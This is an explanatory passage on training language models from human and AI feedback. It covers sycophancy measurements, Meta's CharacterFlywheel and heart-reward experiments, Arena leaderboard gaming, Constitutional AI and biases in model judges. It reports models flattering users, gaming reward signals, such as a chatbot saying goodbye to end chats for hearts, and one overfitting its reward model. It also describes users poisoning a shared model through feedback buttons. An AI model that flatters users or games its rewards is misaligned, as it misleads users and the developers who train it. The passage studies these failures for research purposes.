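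The same researchers wrote prompts for 266 common misconceptions and tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. It preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred the correction, but it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Crowd workers also usually chose the explained correction, but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

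Users of the product might hold the misconceptions, but these workers didn't, so flattery can't fully explain their mistakes. They weren't allowed to look anything up, and the researchers had chosen each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts for its persuasiveness. The workers rewarded answers that sounded right, much as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did.

As with length bias, agreement among raters doesn't rule out this problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) identifies shared working conditions as another possible source of bias that agreement checks would miss.

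### Raters and users compared

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta compared three sets of human choices. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's data from crowd workers, and Chatbot Arena contains votes from users of a public comparison site. Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries and was designed to capture differences in values. The researchers used a language model to assess how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

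| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, excluding ties, the crowd workers and Chatbot Arena's users both chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, compared with 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this agreement was harmless, because a model should agree with true claims. The groups differed most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, where Chatbot Arena's users favoured agreement much more strongly. Their preference for agreement also grew from 7.8 points to 16.3 when more was at stake, while the crowd workers' fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

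This supports using raters to judge personal advice, with some caution. The three groups saw different questions and answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being a user. HH-RLHF's crowd workers also had instructions to judge as if the requests were their own. The instructions and the choice of raters may therefore matter as much as whether the developer pays them.

### How a small bias grows

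Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect once a model trains on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Suppose a user states something false, and the starting model agrees with probability p. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over answers that agree and m₀ the average over answers that correct the user, where r is the reward and β the strength of the drift penalty. After ideal training, the model agrees with probability

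p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀).

Sycophancy therefore rises whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1 under the Bradley–Terry formula. If β is also 0.1 and all answers of the same kind earn the same reward, m₁ is about 2.7 times m₀. A model that agreed with 20% of false claims before training would agree with about 40% afterwards.

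Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. For each prompt containing a mistake, they had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers then made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

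Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when people judge answers to their own prompts, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will favour answers that agree with it. Users who give feedback are nearly always judging answers to their own prompts. Chatbot Arena's results on moral claims fit the conjecture, but nobody has tested it by having the people who wrote the prompts and independent raters judge the same answers.

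### Sycophancy before any feedback

Most sycophancy may start before a model is trained on feedback. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at every stage of training, using three benchmarks. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, when the models had only imitated good answers, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after training on preferences. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

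One of the largest increases in sycophancy came after preference training. OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 81.8% of the time after that stage, and 93.5% after a further stage that used automatic checks as rewards. In 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was sycophantic even before its reinforcement learning began.

These findings don't rule out user feedback as a cause of GPT-4o's behaviour, since Yang and colleagues studied small open models with published training data, not ChatGPT's thumbs data. They also fit Shapira and colleagues' formula, in which the effect of biased feedback depends on the starting model. With the same reward gap as before, a model that started out agreeing with 1% of false claims would end up agreeing with only 2.7%. Cleaning up the examples a model imitates could therefore make later feedback less dangerous. Human preferences may also enter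 through those examples, because OpenAI says some of its own come from existing models, which may already have learned to please people.

### Users who mean harm

Hostile users can also give feedback strategically, and if everyone shares one model, the resulting changes affect everyone. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that people with no access beyond an ordinary feedback button can change a model's behaviour in unrelated conversations. A few hundred examples had a measurable effect, which persisted when the researchers mixed in honest feedback. Developers can make such attacks harder by limiting how much any account or group of similar accounts contributes, and by testing each new version for unexpected changes in its factual claims. Paid raters can be malicious too, but the developer knows who they are and can compare their work with other people's.

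### Checks that can block a release

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would block launches over behavioural problems, even when A/B tests looked good. In its account of the incident, OpenAI didn't specify what score would be bad enough to block a launch.

A useful sycophancy test needs true claims as well as false ones, or a model could pass by contradicting every user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a set of 3,298 messages that vary in whether the user's claim is true, how much is at stake and how open the user seems to disagreement. Their automatic grader agreed with human experts on 92.9% of 99 test examples. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish sycophancy results with new models. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70–85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and encouraging delusions.

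*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google study that extends the tests in the Gemini 3 Pro model card, had people in the United States, Britain and India talk with models about public policy, finance and health. It measured how often the models used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether the conversations changed what participants believed and did. The second measurement matters because a model can influence people without using any tactic on the tester's list.

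Checking delayed outcomes is slower, but it can be done with few people. In Liang and colleagues' shop, about two dozen customers per chatbot would be enough to detect the difference between regret rates of 64% and 23%. A developer could ask a sample of users a week later whether they had followed the advice and how it turned out. When waiting isn't practical, the developer could simulate the outcome, as Liang and colleagues did in training. The simulation must not rely on the chatbot's claims, because the chatbot could then improve its rating by describing a bad product as a good one.

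The developer needs a separate limit for results among vulnerable users, because an average across all users can hide them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 Claude conversations, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about three. The developer would have to write test conversations for this group or search for real ones, and searching raises privacy problems. Williams and colleagues' results suggest that the tests should closely resemble the conversations used in training, because the model may misbehave only when a conversation contains cues it learned in training.

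A developer can also cap the weight of user signals. In the earlier example, flattery scored higher once the user reward had more than a third of the weight. The real threshold isn't known in advance, but a developer can train versions with several weights and reject any that are more sycophantic than the current model. A cap also limits the influence of hostile users.

Capping user signals doesn't correct a bias in the primary reward, which may come from raters. To correct it, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever the model agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement is β log(m₁/m₀), or 0.1 points in the example where agreement rose from 20% to 40%. That penalty would only bring the rate back to 20%. The researchers derived this correction but did not train a model with it. It also requires software that can recognise agreement.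 Agreement can be as subtle as leaving out an objection, so a model trained against that software might learn to agree in ways the software misses.

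## Using raters and users in one system

A developer can collect judgements from both raters and users and use each for a different purpose. Meta did this with the character-playing chatbots that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these chatbots. Meta tested the first seven mostly inside the company, launched the product in July 2024 and released eight more versions by April 2025.

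People talk to these characters for entertainment and company, so there is rarely a correct answer to check. Meta aimed to increase engagement, which it measured by breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among people who used the product at all. Someone who chats on three days out of seven and sends 40 messages contributes 3/7 to the breadth average and 40 to the depth average.

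### One cycle

Each cycle starts with users' conversations with the latest version. Software removes private or unsafe material and thins out near-duplicates. Meta then applies quotas, such as requiring at least 10% of the sample to be first turns and allowing no character to supply more than 3% of it.

Raters read a conversation and choose the more engaging of two replies. In other tasks they chat with a character and compare two replies at every turn. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies. Meta filters the pairs by their differences in length and number of emojis, so that a reward model can't predict the raters' choices from those differences alone.

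Meta trains two kinds of model on this data. Preference models learn from the raters' comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula or a direct choice between two replies. User-signal models learn from users' behaviour in the product, and each predicts a single reaction, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or another message within 10 minutes.

To update the chatbot, Meta has existing models write several replies to each logged message and keeps the best one if its score is high enough. It trains a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to imitate the selected replies, then applies a little DPO for urgent fixes to safety and style, followed by reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, it prefers messages whose replies vary widely in score, as Alibaba did with its shopping assistant. Choosing the messages with the lowest average scores had quadrupled the share of role-play and romantic chats,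 because long conversations score lower regardless of quality.

Finally, Meta typically gives the new version to a random 10% of users for seven days and compares them with another 10% who keep the old one.

### Why raters supplied the main reward

The raters' preferences provide the main reward in reinforcement learning. Predictions of whether users will give a thumbs-up or keep chatting only help to rank the replies the chatbot is trained to imitate. Nie and colleagues say this is because Meta can control which pairs raters see and what they judge, while users' reactions stay noisy even after heavy filtering.

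Raters' preferences did seem to point towards engagement. Before the launch, raters preferred versions 2, 3 and 4 to their predecessors only 50–51% of the time, yet small A/B tests found that depth rose by 2–3% with each. The margin of error for version 4 included zero. In another small study, predicted thumbs-ups and continued chat mostly agreed with the preference model about which versions were better. But the team found four faults in the user signals that reinforcement learning could exploit:

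- Users often ignore a clarifying question and click thumbs-up on the answer that it led to. A model trained on those clicks favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to click at the end of a conversation, when replies are full of thanks and good wishes, so the model learns to reward flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between kinds of chat, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. The model can predict a click by recognising the kind of chat, without assessing the reply.
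- A user who is already pleased may approve of whatever comes next, so the model pays too much attention to the mood of earlier turns.

Some of these faults do more damage than others when a model ranks several replies to the same message. The kind of chat and the user's earlier mood are the same for every reply, so they can't directly favour one over another, although a model that relies on them will rank replies less well. Length and flattery differ between replies, and training can increase both.

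### What happened when hearts became a reward

Another team at Meta did use a user signal in reinforcement learning. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of the company's general chatbot, Meta AI, with three reward models. Two were trained on paid annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and one for safety (0.3). The third predicted whether a user would react to a reply with a heart, which happens about once in 1,000 messages. The researchers varied the third model's weight and ran an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

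| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. But the score based on annotators' judgements fell, so the two sources of feedback gave different results about which chatbot was better. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version trained with the higher weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished talking. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart, so this is an extreme form of the farewell problem seen in the character chatbots.

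The heart model was more useful for predicting how users would react to a new version. Han and colleagues had it score the replies of 10 earlier versions to the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts found in A/B tests. None of those versions had been trained directly on hearts, and the correlation might be weaker for one that had. A developer could therefore keep a user-signal model out of training and use it to screen new versions, alongside tests of helpfulness and accuracy.

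Han and colleagues also suggest, as future work, rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply already has a high helpfulness score. The chatbot could then say goodbye to someone who was leaving but would earn no extra reward for cutting a conversation short.

The two Meta projects differed in how well raters agreed with users, probably because they asked raters different questions. In one, annotators judged helpfulness, and their ratings diverged from users' hearts once the model was trained heavily to earn hearts. In the other, raters judged how engaging replies were, and their ratings largely matched users' thumbs-ups and continued chat.

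### Eight releases and one failure

After the launch, Meta also tracked each version's win rate, which is how often a reward model preferred its replies to the previous version's. Meta used two reward models for this, one trained on users' conversations and the other on conversations held inside the company.

| Version | Win rate, user-traffic model | Win rate, internal-traffic model | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
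|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.38% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.73% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.09% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.12% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.41% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the best score from the user-traffic model and was the only one to reduce depth. Nie and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted, meaning it had learned to satisfy that reward model without becoming more engaging to users. They cite the failure as one reason not to reward user signals directly. However, both win rates come from preference models trained on raters' comparisons, so a developer can over-optimise those too.

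The team decided to keep future win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Its own results don't fit that rule very well, because versions 11 and 14 also exceeded 65% on user traffic and both produced large gains. The gap between the two win rates is a better warning sign here, since it was 27 points for version 12 and less than 11 for every other version. But neither rule has been tested much, because there was only one failure and the margin of error for depth ran from −5.6% to −0.2%.

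The best results were a 19.4% increase in depth for version 13 and an 8.8% increase in breadth for version 14. Six of the eight versions improved both measures, and in four of those six, both gains were larger than the margin of error. Meta's summary says that seven versions improved both, but although seven improved each measure, the exception was a different version for each.

Changes other than better feedback also contributed to the improvement. Version 9 let users ask characters for pictures, and in a separate test this feature raised breadth by 1.7%, almost all of that version's gain. In version 10, characters began sending pictures unprompted, and this was the main source of improvement. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm raised breadth by another 1.52% in its own test.

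Some bad habits had causes other than the reward. In one experiment, the researchers removed every emoji from the text given to the reward model, so that emojis could no longer raise a reply's score. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, because it was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Meta now cleans up the training prompts as well.

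### Whether more engagement is good for users

Engagement is a business measure. When people send 19.4% more messages, they may be enjoying themselves more or finding it harder to stop. Nie and colleagues report no measure that would distinguish the two, such as whether users felt less lonely or were glad they had spent the time. A seven-day test is also too short to detect harm that builds up slowly, and the increase may reflect the novelty of a new version rather than a lasting improvement.

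Rewarding heart reactions produced a chatbot that ended conversations, whereas conversation depth rises when conversations continue. Neither measure distinguishes users who would benefit from another hour of chat from those who would be better off going to bed.

Some evidence suggests that the character chatbots improved in ways users would want. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, according to an AI judge. Raters had flagged such replies and rewritten some of them. However, version 7 scored 50.5% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it started from.

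Using both raters and users doesn't solve the welfare problem here, because Meta asked the raters to judge engagement too. An independent check would need a different question, such as whether users a month later wished they had used the product less.

### One rater or three

Meta also tested whether it was worth paying several raters to judge the same pair. Three raters independently judged each pair in a sample of user traffic. The researchers then trained reward models on different versions of these labels and tested the models in two ways.

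| Training labels | Accuracy against one rater chosen at random | Accuracy where all three raters agreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Only pairs with unanimous raters | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels, including conflicts | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One label per pair, chosen at random | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training on one label per pair worked as well as training on three, at a third of the price. The mistakes of individual raters seem to average out across the training dataset. But they still distort test scores when each answer is checked against a single rater, because a model that correctly predicts the majority label is marked wrong if that rater disagreed. On this test, the trained models looked hardly better than the untrained one.

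A developer could therefore pay for one review of each training pair and three of each test pair. With 50,000 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, that takes 56,000 reviews instead of the 156,000 needed to review every pair three times. Nie and colleagues caution that engagement is a matter of taste, and that factual work may need stricter agreement. Unanimous pairs are also likely to be easier than average, so 71% overstates how well the model handles close calls.

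### How preference labels age

Meta collected comparisons in batches and tested each reward model on later batches. The table gives results for static chats, in which raters judged replies in past conversations.

| Batch (2024) | Model trained on data up to September | Model trained on data up to December |
|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 74.2% |
| October | 57.2% | 73.5% |
| November | 55.8% | 75.4% |
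| December | 57.5% | 74.2% |

The September model's accuracy fell to between 55% and 60% within a month. When the raters themselves chatted with the characters, accuracy fell from 60.8% to about 50%, no better than guessing. But accuracy was no lower in December than in October, so the labels didn't become less useful gradually. The model had learned what raters liked in one batch of replies, which was a poor guide to what they liked in the next.

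The old labels still seemed to be right about the old replies. Adding three more batches slightly improved accuracy on September's comparisons, but accuracy would probably have fallen if raters had changed their minds. Meta deliberately kept its instructions to raters almost constant throughout, which may be why the batches didn't conflict.

Individual judgements also look stable over short periods. *SciArena* (2025), which collected 20,832 votes on AI answers to questions about scientific literature, had experts repeat some of their judgements after at least two weeks and found that their preferences had changed little. Standards can shift over longer periods, though. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined many months of public votes on fixed versions of models and found that people had become harder to please. This should matter more for ratings of single answers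 than for comparisons, because an answer that got a thumbs-up in 2024 might not get one now but could still be better than the answer it is compared with.

Prompts, like labels, go out of date. Meta trained two copies of the same chatbot, one on messages from users of the latest version and the other on messages from users of earlier versions, and compared them in an A/B test. The copy trained on the newer messages had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. As at Alibaba, users can therefore help improve a model without clicking anything.

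### Public votes as a source of preferences

Developers without a popular product can get user preferences from the comparison site Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors vote for one of two anonymous models, a tie or "both are bad". Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that people have cast more than 10 million votes and that Arena's sales of analysis based on users' judgements have reached $100 million a year. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena also gives conversation data to developers who test unreleased models on the site.

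These voters judge answers to their own prompts, as ordinary users do. But unlike most users, they come to compare models and may have no use for the answer after voting.

Estimates of how well users' votes match careful judgement differ widely. Graduate students re-judged a sample of early votes, checking facts with a search engine. They agreed with the voters 73–83% of the time and with one another 79–90% of the time, but the sample paired a strong model with much weaker ones, which makes the better answer easier to spot. Surge AI examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, complaining that voters reward bold headings, emojis and an authoritative tone. Surge sells paid rating, so it benefits if developers distrust free votes.

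Voters do respond to presentation. *RSI Arena* (2026) found that people prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, and describes the correction that Arena has applied by default since May 2025. It adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γz),

where z measures the difference in style and γ is estimated from the votes. For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, before some rescaling. If one answer has 600 tokens and the other 200, z is 0.5. With a γ of 0.6, the longer of two equally good answers would win 57% of the votes, and the correction would stop its model from getting credit for that.

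This correction assumes that style isn't part of quality. But headings can make a long answer easier to use, and some questions need longer answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes from the French government-backed site Compar:IA, notes that earlier research could not determine whether style biased votes or was a sign of a good answer.

A developer can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard. The version Meta released to the public gave plainer, more concise answers. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, changed its rules and said the model appeared to be optimised for human approval.

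Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that access to Arena's data helps developers do this. Most of the researchers worked at or with Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. They also trained three copies of a small model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts from the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

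LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show that human voters would prefer the trained model. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but the training may still have made the model better at Arena's kind of prompt and no better at academic questions. Singh and colleagues also found that 7.3% of one month's prompts reappeared word for word the next month, so a developer with recent data can see some of the test prompts in advance.

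The two sides also disagree about private testing. Meta tested 27 unreleased variants before launching Llama 4, and a developer that publishes only the best of many scores will benefit from luck. LMArena estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points to the published score, enough to win 51.6% of votes against an equal model, and said this advantage would vanish as new votes arrived. Arena still allows developers to test several variants privately, but marks a model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after release.

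For training, a developer can try to separate careful voters from careless ones. *Users as Annotators* (2025) does this by showing users answers from a stronger and a weaker model and tracking how often each person prefers the stronger one. Suppose attentive users choose the stronger model's answer 75% of the time and inattentive users 50%. An attentive user is then about 14 times as likely as an inattentive one to choose it 15 times out of 20. Both are almost equally likely to choose it two times out of three, so the method needs people who vote often. It could also discard people with unusual tastes, because a user who consistently prefers the weaker model's short answers would look careless even if they read every word.

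## Replacing human labels with a model's judgements

Public votes and clicks are cheap, but the developer can't tell the people who provide them how to judge. A language model follows written instructions and needs no contract or training period. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces people's judgements with those of a model, called the judge. According to Lambert, many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of human preference data.

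### How a model labels a pair

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe a procedure that researchers at Google used in 2023. To label two summaries of the same text, the developer takes these steps:

1. Write a prompt that contains instructions, the text and the two summaries, numbered 1 and 2. The instructions can be a single sentence or a page of criteria like those that human raters receive. The developer may also include some labelled examples.
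2. Ask the judge to explain which summary is better.
3. Add the explanation to the prompt and end it with "Preferred Summary=", so that the next token should be 1 or 2.
4. Read the probability of each number instead of letting the judge write one. If 1 has a probability of 72% and 2 has 18%, rescaling them to sum to one gives 80% and 20%.
5. Swap the summaries and repeat, because judges tend to favour one position. If the same summary gets 60% when it comes second, its average is 70%.

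The result is a soft label of 0.7 for one summary and 0.3 for the other. If d is the first summary's score minus the second's, the reward model's loss for this pair is

−0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log σ(−d).

This is lowest when d is about 0.85, the gap at which the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 70% preference. If the label recorded only the winner, training would keep pushing the scores apart, and a near-tie would count as much as a clear win. The rest of training works as it does with human labels.

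The prompt affects how often a model's labels match human ones. With a one-sentence instruction, Google's PaLM 2 Large matched human choices on 76.1% of the summary pairs. Giving it detailed criteria and asking it to explain its reasoning raised this to 78.0%. Examples didn't help with summaries, and adding eight of them to the detailed prompt cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. Averaging the verdicts from 16 randomly varied explanations also made the labels worse.

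Lee and colleagues point out that human raters agreed with one another on only 73–77% of pairs in the same dataset. This comparison favours the model judge, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where a person had expressed a strong preference, and human raters would probably agree more often on those pairs too.

A judge can also score each answer separately, but *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, uses comparisons because judges often give identical scores to similar answers.

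### AI and human labels compared

Lee and colleagues trained PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the smallest model in the family, once on AI labels and once on human labels. People rather than an AI judge then compared the results. Because trained models tend to write longer answers, the researchers also estimated how often each model would have won if the answers had been the same length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
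|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels beat starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels beat starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The small differences between AI and human labels were not statistically significant. In a third task, people judged answers to risky requests. They rated 88% of answers from the model trained on AI labels as harmless, compared with 76% from the one trained on human labels and 64% from the starting model.

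The AI labels did as well as human labels even though they led to less accurate reward models. On summaries, the reward model trained on human labels predicted held-out human choices 79.3% of the time, against 74.2% for the one trained on AI labels. The model trained on human labels had an advantage in this test because its training and test labels came from the same raters. Combining both kinds of label worked no better than using human labels alone, although the researchers tried only one way of combining them.

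They estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI price covers running GPT-4 twice on a prompt averaging 830 tokens, once for each order of the two responses, with a short explanation each time. At these prices, 50,000 labels would cost $3,000 from a model and $33,500 from people. The estimate leaves out the cost of setting up the judge and of training or hiring expert raters. It also applies to short Reddit posts, and a judge that has to search the web or run code would cost more. Even in text-only work, *TaP* used GPT-4 to label only the pairs whose prompts GPT-4 had written, because using it for every pair would have been too expensive.

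The experiment used PaLM 2, which is now obsolete, but a more lasting limitation is that the judge in the main comparison was much larger than the model being trained. The small model was therefore partly learning from a stronger one. A company training the strongest model available has no stronger judge to use.

### Written principles as instructions

Anthropic had already used AI feedback to train a model to avoid harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 principles, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer, and used them in two stages of training.

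In the first stage, a model answered requests designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised its own answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. If someone asked how to read a neighbour's post, for example, the model might first explain how to steam open an envelope. It would then criticise this answer for helping the user invade someone's privacy, and replace it with a refusal. The researchers trained the model to imitate the revised answers.

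In the second stage, the retrained model wrote two answers to each request, and a judge model compared them according to a randomly chosen principle. The researchers used the probabilities it assigned to the two answers as soft labels. When the judge explained its reasoning first, these probabilities tended to be close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers restricted them to between 40% and 60% to avoid training the model to overreact.

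People still supplied the labels for helpfulness, and one reward model learned from both human and AI labels. Lee and colleagues note that the study didn't compare the two directly, which is why Google's later experiment was needed.

With a written list of principles, people use their judgement to write instructions for a model instead of labelling each example. Anyone can read and dispute 16 principles, which isn't practical with 100,000 labels. But the model still has to interpret "harmful" in each case, and its interpretation may differ from that of the people who wrote the principle. In Coyne's terms, using a model this way is extension, since it applies the designers' views to cases they have no time to consider. It can't provide authority, because the public didn't choose the model or the principles.

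In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that mainly explains why the model should act in certain ways, but also sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases. *Claude's new constitution* reports that the company uses the document at several stages of training, and that Claude uses it to produce training data, including answers that fit the constitution and rankings of possible answers. These rankings serve the same purpose as the AI comparisons of 2022, but Anthropic didn't say how much of its preference data comes from them.

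### Models that judge their own answers

A model can learn something from its own judgements because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. If it writes a good answer and a bad one and usually picks the good one, training on its choices will make good answers more common. But if a misconception leads it to pick the bad answer 60% of the time, training will strengthen the misconception, and more of the model's own labels won't correct it.

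Lee and colleagues found evidence that a model can improve with feedback from a judge its own size. When PaLM 2 Extra-Small judged summaries for a model of the same size, people preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. That was close to the 71% achieved with a much larger judge, although the small judge matched human choices on only 62.7% of pairs.

They also tried dropping the reward model and having the judge score each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average score weighted by probability, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the judge gives 6 a probability of 20%, 7 a probability of 50% and 8 a probability of 30%, the average before rescaling is 7.1. This avoids training a reward model on answers that soon go out of date, but the judge has to run throughout training. On summaries, the trained model beat the starting model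 74% of the time. In helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting model were the same model, and people still preferred the trained version 66% of the time.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) at Meta repeatedly trained a model on its own judgements. A Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters wrote several answers to each prompt, scored them out of 5 and was trained with DPO on the best and worst. The improved model then judged the next round. After two rounds, its AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%, but its answers had also become more than twice as long. AlpacaEval's AI judge tends to favour longer answers, so some of the gain may have come from length.

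Another weakness of the cycle was that it trained the model mainly to answer, not to judge. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) also had a model compare its own judgements and trained it to prefer the better ones. This raised the AlpacaEval win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 22.9% to 39.4%, after a correction for length.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), written mainly at Microsoft, reports a less encouraging result. The team trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels, used its scores to select the labels that looked most reliable, and trained a new reward model on those. After five rounds without any human labels, the reward model's accuracy on a dialogue dataset had risen from 75.0% to 75.7%. With human labels on selected pairs, it reached 87.7%. Filtering by the reward model's scores could remove labels that didn't fit the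 general pattern, but it couldn't detect errors in the pattern itself.

Self-judgement therefore works better when the standard comes from outside the model. For example, Claude ranks possible answers using a document that people wrote.

### Position, length and self-preference

Judges have some of the same biases as people, along with others that come from being models. Position bias is the easiest to measure, because the developer only has to swap the answers. In Google's test on summaries, Lee and colleagues counted how often each judge chose the same position both times:

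| Judge | Chose the same position twice | Which position it then favoured | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 18% | First (94%) | 78.0% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 21% | Second (91%) | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 56% | Second (99%) | 62.7% |

Averaging the two orders stops position from deciding the label, but it can't supply a preference the model doesn't have. As a rough calculation, if a coin toss settled every pair on which the judge contradicted itself, the smallest judge would have matched people on about 79% of the remaining pairs and the largest on about 84%. Most of the 15-point gap in overall agreement would then come from pairs where the small judge had no consistent preference. A developer could drop such pairs or have people label them.

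Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct a judge's bias towards longer ones, because the longer answer is longer in either position. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked a GPT-4 model to be more or less verbose and compared the results with its ordinary answers. Its win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was concise to 64.3% when it was verbose. Estimating what the judge would have chosen if the answers were equally long narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%.

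A judge may also favour its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models could often tell their own summaries from those written by people or other models. Training models to recognise their own summaries better also made them prefer those summaries more. This bias matters most when the two answers come from different models. If the same model wrote both, the judge has no obvious reason to favour either as its own, though it may still prefer the one closer to its usual style.

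*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) describes a dataset built with several precautions. Each pair consists of two trajectories, the complete sequences of steps that AI agents take during a task. None of the models that generated the trajectories served as judges. Three judges scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the middle score. They then had a model compare the two trajectories directly, and kept the pair only if this comparison agreed with the scores. They deliberately included pairs whose scores were one point apart as well as pairs with larger gaps.

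### Errors that judges share

A panel of model judges, like a panel of human raters, can't correct a mistake that all its members make, and their unanimous votes will make the bad labels look reliable. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so their errors are likely to overlap.

Errors shared by the judge and the policy are worse, because training rewards them. If both treat a discontinued medicine as still on sale, the judge will rate the answer that recommends it higher, and the policy will learn to recommend it more confidently. A second judge with the same error won't reveal the problem. Lee and colleagues warn that AI labels can pass on a judge's biases, which training can then amplify. They think labels from carefully trained human experts should remain the standard in medicine, law and employment.

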